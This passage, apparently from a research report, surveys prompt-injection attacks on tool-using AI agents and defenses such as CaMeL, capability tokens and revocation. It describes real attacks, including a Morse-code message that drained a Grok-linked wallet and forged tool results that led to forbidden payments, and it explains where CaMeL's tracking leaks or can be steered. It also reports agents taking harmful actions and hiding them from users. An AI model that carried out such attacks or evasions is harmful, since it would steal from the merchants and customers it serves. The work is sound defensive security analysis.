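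Choosing a leading model doesn't remove the problem either. In a three-week public competition that Gray Swan describes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3% succeeded, meaning the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. A shop that handles thousands of emails a day can't ignore that rate, especially when an attacker can send another email for free.

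How much the model matters seems to depend on how broad the agent's authority is. At one level of Uchibeke's bank, the policy let the agent pay anyone, so an attacker only had to get past the model. The rate of transfers there ranged from zero to 42.4%, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra had the zero rate, partly because OpenAI's input filter blocked some prompts before they reached the model. At the three levels with restricted recipients, the models together paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.2% of runs, and five of the fourteen never did. The levels also differed in their instructions and in the attacks people tried, so this isn't a clean comparison. But the result is consistent with how the check works, since software that blocks every recipient outside a list prevents losses to outsiders regardless of the model.

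### Password resets at Meta

A missing value check caused a security failure at Meta in 2026. Meta's AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram could send a password reset link to an email address the user provided. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system failed to check that the address belonged to the account. Strangers could therefore give their own address, receive the link and take over any account that lacked two-factor authentication.

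Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the trick had circulated on Telegram and that vandals briefly defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account. Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 affected people in total. The letter to Nebraska describes the count for that state as an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners.

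The support system had the authority to send a working reset link for somebody's account, and it used that authority on behalf of strangers who didn't have it. Meta maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, whereas press accounts describe people tricking a chatbot. The difference hardly matters for a classification by authority, because either way a system that could reset passwords let whoever was asking choose where the link went. A more capable model wouldn't have fixed the code that Meta blames.

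The incident also shows that some checks need more than a list. Every Instagram user's address is a legitimate destination for a reset link, but only for that user's account. ScopeGate's second check compares each value with its own fixed list, so it would accept a valid account and a valid address that don't belong together. Meta needed to look up the address on the account and compare it with the one requested. It told the attorney general it would add this check before relaunching the tool.

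### Is it really a confused deputy?

Meta's failure closely resembles the accident with Hardy's compiler, because in both cases the person making the request supplied a destination they had no right to use. In prompt injection, the attacker may not be the person making the request. The merchant or an employee gives the agent a task, and the attacker only wrote something the agent reads while doing it.

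*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves "confused deputy" for cases where an authenticated user gets the agent to use a permission that the user lacks, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salary. By that definition, the Tymshare customer confused a deputy, but the sender of a poisoned email doesn't, because the sender never logged in or started the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also counts indirect injection as a confused-deputy attack, since someone without authority causes the agent to use its own. The broader definition is more useful for classification, because the shop loses the same money either way and the same permission makes the loss possible. The narrower one is better for choosing a fix. Running the agent with the employee's own rights would protect the salaries, but running it with the merchant's rights wouldn't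 protect the payout account, because the merchant is allowed to change it.

The analogy is weaker in how the deputy gets its instructions. The compiler served two masters, as Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) puts it, but unlike the payment agent, it received their instructions separately, so Hardy could give each purpose its own capability.

A language model has no such separation. The shop's instructions, the customer's email and the results of earlier tool calls all reach it as one sequence of text. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note from the University of Illinois, explains that the model may follow a command from any part of that sequence. Developers can label the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) objects in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that such methods impose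 a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make. The NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

Some attackers in Uchibeke's competition exploited this by typing a fake result from the bank agent's recipient-verification tool into their own messages. When Uchibeke replayed 103 of these attempts in full, they led to 111 payments to forbidden recipients, all from seven of the fourteen models. A conventional program would have received the tool's result through a separate channel that customers couldn't write to. The authorization check stopped all of these payments because it depended only on the recipient, not on the conversation.

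Attackers have also taken money by controlling what an agent treats as an order. In May 2026, someone sent a message in Morse code to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), this led a second agent, Bankrbot, to transfer tokens worth at least $150,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr's founder, only Grok's X account controlled the wallet. The attacker had first given the wallet a digital collectible that, together with a crafted reply, unlocked the transfer tools. An outsider could therefore expand the agent's authority before misusing it, and a classification made the day before would have been out of date. The wallet's operators later recovered about 80% of the money.

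The NCSC concludes that organizations can't eliminate injection, so they should reduce its likelihood and impact. *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes advice that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Hardy's remedy for confused deputies works on the redirected payout as well as it did on BILL, so The Record goes too far when it says that the traditional fixes don't apply to language models. If the agent held a reference to the merchant's account and had no way to write down another account number, the planted text couldn't redirect the payment, though the remedy wouldn't help the agent determine whose wish it was carrying out.

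Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *SoK*, that fixed permissions can't govern agents at all. They argue that no program can decide, for every possible agent and input, whether the agent will attempt a forbidden action, because such a program could also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. But ScopeGate doesn't need to predict what an agent will attempt, because it blocks a forbidden call when the agent makes it. Shi and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that one permission can serve opposite purposes. An agent allowed to read email can use the same permission to summarize meeting notes or to find password reset links.

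### Refunds that pass every check

Suppose a customer who has sent nothing back emails to say that the warehouse has confirmed the return of twelve pairs of shoes. The assistant treats this as fact and issues twelve refunds. ScopeGate would allow all of them because the assistant is permitted to use the refund tool, the money goes back to the card that paid for the orders, each amount is below 200 euros, and each call has its own idempotency key. The shop could lose up to 2,400 euros. The customer influenced the assistant's decision without naming a forbidden target, which Rajani and colleagues call implicit designation.

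Some of the payments that Uchibeke's check allowed may be of this kind. Every prompt in the test came from the competition's attackers, and 25,370 runs ended in a payment to an approved recipient. Nearly all of these runs were at a level where the agent had instructions to process properly documented transfers, so many of the payments followed the policy. Uchibeke recorded where the money went but not whether the requester was entitled to it. Planned human labeling of about 300 runs remained unfinished.

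The shop can turn some of these judgments into checks. If the warehouse scans every returned parcel, the software can require that scan before allowing a refund, regardless of the sentence in the email. Receipts can provide a similar check on purchases. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave agents a small budget to buy data from simulated sellers, some of which asked for payment again after the agent had paid. Agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. A spending ceiling wouldn't have stopped these charges, because they fit within the budget and could be as small as a tenth of a cent, but a comparison with earlier receipts would have.

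The models differed greatly even with the same budget. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. On 26 tasks testing resistance to dishonest sellers, GPT-6 Astra passed every one and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed two. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They work for a company that runs a gateway for AI models, and they recommend granting spending authority according to each model's measured performance. Under that approach, the choice of model would help determine an agent's permissions, so a classification by authority would indirectly reflect the model.

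Other harms don't require the agent to make a payment call. In a proof of concept described in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) sent a customer of the online bank Bunq two cents, with instructions hidden in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could present the customer with a convincing phishing message. The researchers then helped the bank secure the assistant. A check on payment values would not have stopped the attack, because it used only the assistant's authority to read transactions and talk to the customer.

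In the refund shop, no database records whether a pair of shoes arrived damaged. An honest claim and a fraudulent one produce the same call, with the same tool, card and amount. A human clerk can't always tell them apart either, but the clerk knows that the claim came from the customer and that the rule about when to pay came from the shop. If the customer's email includes an invented rule, such as "damage claims need no photograph this week", and the model follows it, the resulting call contains only an order number, an amount and an approved account, so ScopeGate can't detect that the customer wrote the rule.

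## CaMeL: permissions attached to data

ScopeGate checks the values in a call but has no record of who supplied them. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, records this in tags attached to every value an agent handles, and checks the tags before a tool runs. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The name stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but the tags aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, because holding one doesn't give a program the right to do anything. They are closer to the influence labels that Rajani and colleagues used after proving that capabilities alone don't stop every confused deputy.

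CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. One, the planner, reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees emails, web pages or files. The other, the reader, extracts what the task needs from that material, but has no tools. Planted text can therefore distort what the reader extracts, but can't make it start a payment.

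### Sending Bob a document

Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and reproduces their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, adding that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

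1. The planner writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the notes, asks the reader for the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document, and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and tags them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The reader finds the name and the address. The interpreter stores both as variables and tags them as derived from the notes. The planner never sees them.
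4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.
5. When the program reaches the email tool, the interpreter first runs a policy. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, this is a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Suppose someone has edited the notes and replaced Bob's address with their own. Splitting the work between two models doesn't prevent the theft, because the program is exactly what the user wanted, and it sends the document to whatever address the reader finds. The policy in the fifth step can prevent it, for example by requiring that the recipient already have permission to read the document, or that the address come from a trusted source, such as the user's request. Unlike ScopeGate's list of accounts, the second rule works for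 addresses that nobody approved in advance.

Bob's real address would also come from the notes, so the second rule would block the legitimate request too. The system can ask the user to approve an unknown address, but Willison worries that people who see many such questions end up approving everything. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison still finds such work hard after two decades in application security.

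A better policy can't fully solve this problem. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) consider a check that decides whether to accept a value, such as an account number, found in a record. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts the value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. They proved that for any check that sees only text, p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A). TV(P_L, P_A) is the total variation distance between the distributions of legitimate and forged texts, which measures how well the two can be told apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the forgery is perfect, the check must accept both equally often. Tags don't help when both versions arrive through the same file, because both get the same tag, so the check needs information about who wrote that line of the notes.

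### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence about CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a text file, and 35 attacker goals, such as diverting money. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 attacked cases. In each case, the benchmark plants the attacker's instructions in something a tool returns, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

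CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to the abstract of the revised paper by Debenedetti and colleagues. The loss can be much larger with a particular model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) quotes published figures in which GPT-4o with CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. In the paper's own tests, undefended GPT-4o completed 83.0% of tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. With attacks present, CaMeL completed slightly more of the users' tasks, 54.5% against 50.0%. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

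In later reruns, CaMeL again stopped the attacks but completed fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defense, an adapted version of CaMeL let none of 629 attacks through but completed only 29 of 97 attack-free tasks. The adaptation may explain part of the drop. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran each bank task three times with the policies on and three times with them off. GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off. With them on, it completed 18, and no attack succeeded in any finished run. MiMo-v2.5 dropped from 34 completed runs to 18.

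The policies block many legitimate tasks because those tasks resemble attacks. To pay a bill saved in a file, the agent has to take the account number from the file, and a policy that treats file data as untrusted blocks the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran all 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL and their own extension of it both blocked 17 of the plans. On another 22 tasks, both systems allowed the plan but it didn't do what the user wanted, a failure that a stronger planner might avoid.

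Garby and colleagues recover most of the loss by letting the planner grant exceptions. Their agent, Randori, can mark a specific untrusted value as acceptable for a specific tool, but only in the program, before any untrusted data arrives. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task, which told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this when a user leaves the whole decision to a document, because whoever writes the document then makes the decision.

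### What planted text can still do

CaMeL's central guarantee is that untrusted text can't add a step to the program, but such text can still determine which of the existing steps run. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, where they adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice covering the page. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, so that the agent follows the cookie-notice branch and clicks through to the attacker's site. Policies are little help here, because a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

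In the refund shop, a planner might write an instruction to refund the order if the reader reports that the shoes arrived damaged. A customer who invents a rule about photographs can't change that instruction, but can still cause the reader to report damage. CaMeL tracks influence through conditions, so a strict policy could refuse any refund that depends on the customer's email. That policy would refuse every damage claim, honest or not, because the claims all come from customers.

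Untrusted text can also do harm without influencing a sensitive tool call. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, planted text can make the reader's summary false or turn it into a phishing message, as in the attack on Bunq's assistant.

CaMeL's tracking can let secrets leak. Garby and colleagues give an example with two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, that both start as true and public. If the customer's bank balance is above some threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. If *rich* is true at the end, it emails an outsider. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes *rich*. CaMeL updates a variable's tags only on the branch the program takes, so *rich* still counts as public and the email goes out, even though *rich* now reveals that the balance is high. The leak means CaMeL's guarantee is incomplete, but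 it isn't easy to exploit because planted text can't make the planner write this program.

The other leak that Garby and colleagues describe comes from outside the interpreter, where CaMeL retries failed programs in an ordinary loop that doesn't track tags. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Randori avoids this by testing its program in a simulated world until it works, then running it once in the real one. It is written in a language whose rules Garby and colleagues proved sound in the Lean proof assistant. The proof rules out secrets leaking into public outputs, but not the single bit that a program can reveal by failing to finish.

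### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A CaMeL planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. This suits AgentDojo, where only six of the 97 tasks require a change of plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require one. For example, an agent might reach a checkout page and find that it has to log in first. The instruction to log in is harmless and necessary, but it comes from a web page, so a CaMeL agent can act on it only if the planner anticipated it. *AgentDyn* found that CaMeL was among the defenses whose usefulness dropped severely on the new tasks, because it relies heavily on its initial plan.

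*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much the user leaves open. A user can specify both the action and its details ("pay 50 euros to this account"), specify the action but leave the details to a document ("pay this bill"), or leave even the action to the document ("do what this email asks"). CaMeL handles fully specified requests well. When the user asks it to pay a bill, the outcome depends on the policy for untrusted account numbers. When the user asks it to do whatever an email says, the planner can't plan the actions because the request doesn't specify any.

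The planner can defeat the separation of planner and reader by writing an unsafe program. In tests by Garby and colleagues with policies turned off, one task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that read each line of the file and called whichever tool the line named. The attacker's text never reached the planner, but it could now trigger calls to any tool. How well the separation works therefore depends on the program the planner writes, and the choice of model affects that program.

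Better planners and longer programs recover some of the lost usefulness. Foerster and colleagues' programs for computer tasks made about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program consisted of fallback steps that didn't run. With these programs, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve on such tasks without the separation. FIDES, a similar system, instead calls the planner again after each step while hiding what the tools returned.

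### Tags that get lost

Tags protect an agent only while they stay attached to the data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, had its own reader summarize the result, and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator ignored the instruction, but the orchestrator put the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The planner added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

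Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which mustn't depend on anything a tool returned, and a set of variables, which keep their tags and which the receiving planner can't see. This stopped every attack in their multi-agent version of AgentDojo and made the agents only slightly less useful than running CaMeL separately in each one. CaMeL itself caused a larger loss. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies switched on, it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

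When a conversation gets too long, agent software has a model summarize the earlier part, which can erase the distinction between the user's request and text from other sources. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, and in every case the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. They then tested Progent, a defense that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. In the test, the user had named an account for the rent, and an attacker's notice mentioned a different one. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. A CaMeL planner that took such a summary for the user's request would presumably have the same problem. Fei and colleagues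 propose authenticating each user message on arrival and passing it unchanged to the software that sets permissions, while the agent works from the summary.

Systems can also attach too many tags. If a model reads ten documents and uses one, a cautious system gives the answer the tags of all ten, and after a few steps everything counts as untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the other tags. On AgentDojo, a policy using the reduced tags still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. But relying on an estimate gives up part of CaMeL's appeal, which was that security didn't depend on a model's judgment.

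### The same tools with different risks

Peters-Gill and colleagues kept the tools the same while changing how data was treated, which makes their results useful for classification. The table gives each model's attack success rate over 949 attacked cases.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
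| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A classification based only on the list of tools would put every cell of this table in one class. CaMeL nearly eliminates the differences in risk between models, which are large without it. The low rates in the first column should be interpreted cautiously. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may be specific to the benchmark's attacks, since large public competitions have found attacks that work on every leading model tested.

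A classification can account for this by recording permitted flows as well as permissions. Let F be the set of (data source, tool argument) pairs for which the policies let data from the source reach the argument. An agent's class then depends on its permissions, P, and on F. If F′ includes everything in F, then class(P, F) ≤ class(P, F′), so allowing another flow never lowers the class. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly distinguishes a graph of who delegated authority to whom from a graph of where information came from, and says the system should consult both at every tool call.

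The deployer can write down most of F before the agent starts work. Nikolaou and colleagues translated 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo into rules that software can check against a program before running it. The other six depend on facts that change, such as who currently has access to a shared file. Checking the whole program also allows rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express such rules.

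F also depends on how a company divides tools among its agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that this kind of tracking can reduce usefulness less when only particular agents have the sensitive tools. The refund shop could have one agent read complaints and another issue refunds, with only an order number and a yes or no passed between them. If the amount must come from the order database and the destination from the original payment, a lying customer can influence whether the shop pays a refund, but not the amount or the recipient.

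## Delegation tokens that can only be narrowed

When a shop splits its refund work among several agents, each needs some authority over the payment system. The simplest method is to share one access key, which gives every agent all the access the key allows. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call this impersonation in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*. The owner can't cut off one recipient without changing the key for everyone, and the logs can't show who acted. The report reserves "delegation" for a separate right that the giver can trace to its recipient and revoke without affecting the others.

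A forwarder, like the one Alice put between Bob and Carol, can provide such a right, but somebody has to keep it running and every request has to pass through it. The credential itself can carry the limits instead, so that any holder can add more before passing it on.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential of this kind for cloud services. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from an HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key or work out the key from the string.

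Suppose a payment provider keeps a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*. The signature changes each time someone adds a caveat:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, *id*)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 200")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "customer = Ana")

The shop receives *id* and s₀. To add the first limit, its software computes s₁ with s₀ as the key, then passes on the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. The next holder adds the customer limit in the same way and passes on s₂. An agent that receives this macaroon and wants to remove the customer limit would need s₁, which the macaroon no longer contains. Deleting the caveat's text wouldn't work either, because the provider recomputes the chain from K and the text it receives, and the result wouldn't match s₂.

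Adding a looser caveat has no effect, because the provider requires every caveat to hold. A macaroon with both "amount ≤ 200" and "amount ≤ 500" still limits the amount to 200. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that a particular user is still logged in.

Nobody has to contact the provider to add a limit, and the computation is fast. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 microseconds for an RSA signature, a common public-key method.

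Macaroons have two drawbacks for agents that belong to different companies. First, anyone who copies a macaroon can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular holder, and agents exchange a lot of text that others can read. Second, checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can issue new macaroons without limits. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), one of several overlapping proposals for agent credentials, uses public-key signatures instead.

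### The draft standard for agent tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) also uses public-key signatures. It extends OAuth, the protocol that lets one website act on a user's account at another. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that standardizes internet protocols. It first appeared in March 2026, was revised in June, and remains an individual proposal. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which has the reference implementation.

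A root issuer, such as the shop's login server, signs a root token that lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may supply. The token also contains its holder's public key. The holder can use its private key to sign a derived token for another agent, without contacting the root issuer. When an agent calls a tool, it presents the whole chain of tokens to an enforcement point, which is software in front of the tool. The enforcement point needs only the root issuer's public key to check the chain.

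Let C(T) be the set of tool calls that token T permits. The central rule is C(child) ⊆ C(parent), and the enforcement point makes six kinds of check to uphold it:

1. The holder of the parent token signed the child token.
2. The child is one step deeper than its parent and within the maximum depth. A holder can lower that maximum but can't raise it.
3. The child expires no later than its parent.
4. The parent lists every tool that the child lists, and the child's limits on each value are at least as strict.
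5. The child contains a cryptographic fingerprint of its parent. Otherwise, if an agent held similar tokens for two tasks, someone could attach a child made for one task to the other.
6. The agent making the call holds the private key for the last token, which it proves by signing the tool's name and the exact values.

The enforcement point rejects the call if any check fails. For irreversible actions such as payments, it must also record which signed calls it has accepted, so that nobody can reuse one.

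The fourth check is easy for numbers and lists but hard for more flexible conditions. The March version let issuers write limits as logical expressions. Suppose a parent token has the limit "amount < 10000" and a child has "(amount < 10000) and true or amount < 1000000". A careless check would accept the child's limit because it starts with the parent's, but computers evaluate "and" before "or", so the child allows any amount under a million. Niyikiza dealt with this by requiring parentheses around every added clause. Negation is also hard to check, since "any customer except Ana" is broader than "any customer except Ana and Ben" even though it lists fewer names.

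The June revision removed logical expressions, text patterns and negation from the core design, though developers can still register extensions. This makes the tokens less flexible but easier to classify, because classifying by authority requires knowing which of two permissions is broader. The proof that the fourth check always works was still unfinished in June. According to the March version, an automated search found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values.

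Neil Madden, who favors macaroon tokens, objected on the OAuth mailing list that parent tokens stay valid after a child token is created and travel along with the chain. He asked what stops the last agent from reusing one. Niyikiza replied in June 2026 that an agent can't use a parent token without the parent's private key. Parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because a coordinating agent often creates several child tokens and keeps working itself. Niyikiza conceded that macaroons have a protection the draft lacks, since adding a caveat to a macaroon replaces the old signature. The draft's security depends on each agent keeping its private key secret, so the keys should be in ordinary software that the model can't read. Otherwise, planted text might persuade the model to reveal them.

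### A refund in three steps

Suppose the refund assistant now coordinates two other agents. A returns agent decides which claims to accept, and a payout agent sends the money. Three customers have open claims. The shop issues the root token W0 to the refund assistant. The refund assistant derives W1 from W0 for the returns agent, and the returns agent derives W2 from W1 for the payout agent.

| Token | Holder | Amount per refund | Customers | Expires |
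|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | Refund assistant | €0 to €200 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | 18:00 |
| W1 | Returns agent | €0 to €100 | Ana, Ben | 12:00 |
| W2 | Payout agent | €0 to €45 | Ana | 10:05 |

Treat each token as the set of all combinations of amount, customer and time that it permits. A refund of 45 euros to Ana at 10:02 belongs to all three sets, while a refund of 80 euros to Ben at 11:00 belongs to W0 and W1 but not W2. The chain is valid only if

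W2 ⊆ W1 ⊆ W0.

If an email persuades the payout agent to refund Chloe, the enforcement point rejects the request because W2 covers only Ana. If the returns agent writes a limit of 150 euros into W2, the chain fails the fourth check, and the payout agent can't use W2 even for a refund of 45 euros. The draft also prohibits any value that the token doesn't mention, so the payout agent can't turn 45 euros into 45 pounds by adding a currency to its request unless the shop listed currency as a permitted field.

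The June revision limits its claim about confused deputies accordingly. A token for exactly one resource, created by whoever assigns the task, works like the capabilities in Hardy's remedy for the compiler. A token that covers several resources still lets an attacker choose among them. For example, an attacker could steer the holder of W1 from Ana to Ben, but not to Chloe.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and requires a new token for each call an agent proposes. The agent sends the proposed call and its purpose to a policy engine, which is ordinary software. The engine issues a signed token only if the policy allows that tool for that purpose and the agent meets several other conditions. For example, a payment's recipient must not come solely from untrusted text, a rule similar to CaMeL's. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds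 and covers one call. A gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool.

The model declares the purpose, so planted text could make it declare a false one. Suresh and Gao use the purpose to prevent the agent from using a token for anything other than the purpose it was issued for, not as evidence of good behavior.

An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If the parent token has action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, the child token must satisfy

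a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The first two conditions make this rule less flexible than the draft's. A child token can allow fewer calls and less time than its parent, but it must cover the same resource. The refund assistant therefore couldn't use this rule to narrow a right from three customers to one, and would need the policy engine to issue a separate token.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases and on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. They ran each test once.

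| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used values the policy didn't protect, or planted values in fields nobody had marked as untrusted. So even with a strict gateway, the remaining risk depended partly on the model and partly on how thorough the policy was.

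These benchmarks use a single agent, so they test the checks on each call but not delegation. The evidence on delegation is much more limited. In scenarios that Suresh and Gao wrote themselves, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. This suggests that the software follows its rule, but provides little evidence of how it would handle attackers who look for ways around it. Verifying a three-level delegation chain took a median of 151 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to choose an action.

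### How long a withdrawn right keeps working

If a gateway checks tokens without contacting anyone, it can't learn that someone has withdrawn one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation in such systems as "largely unsolved". Niyikiza leaves it out of the draft and recommends short lifetimes. The main options trade speed against cost:

| Method | How long a withdrawn right can still work | Main cost |
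|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Until the token expires | Frequent renewal |
| Revocation list | Until the gateway next fetches the list | Storing and distributing the list |
| Online check | Until the next call | A network request for each check |

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) suggests that tokens expire after around five minutes. An agent could then keep using a withdrawn right for five minutes at most, and would need 96 tokens in an eight-hour day, compared with 960 at AgentCap's 30-second lifetime.

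A short lifetime on the last token doesn't let the shop cut off every agent quickly, though. If the shop stops trusting the payout agent at 10:01, W2 expires four minutes later. But if it stops trusting the returns agent then, that agent can keep creating five-minute tokens until W1 expires at noon. The delay depends on the lifetime of the token the shop wants to withdraw, and tokens near the root usually last longest.

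**Revocation lists.** The cloud company Fly.io uses macaroons in production. Revocation lists make up most of the data in its token database, according to its post *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025). Fly.io's machines store the results of earlier checks, so over 98% of checks never reach that database, according to the same post as quoted by sysdesign-wiki. The machines regularly check the database for new revocations and delete the affected results. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary, a machine that loses contact for too long deletes all its stored results and must check online. Until then, it may continue to accept a revoked token. Expiry dates also help because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, a system can delete its record of a revoked right once that right would have expired anyway.

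Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay of an online check is usually acceptable because network access is nearly universal. A service can check every token in the chain this way, which lets the shop cut off any branch, but the delay grows with the chain's length. If each request took 50 milliseconds, a three-token chain would take 150 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long as AgentCap's check. AgentCap also checks every link for revocation, but it can use its own records because one operator runs the whole system. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run systems to future work.

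A caveat in a macaroon can require recent proof from a revocation service that the macaroon hasn't been revoked. The proof might last a few seconds or minutes, and one proof can cover hundreds of macaroons, so the agent doesn't need a network request for each call.

Revocation can also end too little or too much. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that OAuth's standard method for exchanging one token for another doesn't require a lasting link between the two, so revoking the first may leave the second working. Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, normally revokes child tokens along with their parent. *VERA* (2026) considers agents with several parents. Suppose the payout agent also works for a warranty agent, and the shop wants to end only the payout agent's work on returns. Standard methods for revoking certificates cancel the agent's credential, which would stop both jobs.

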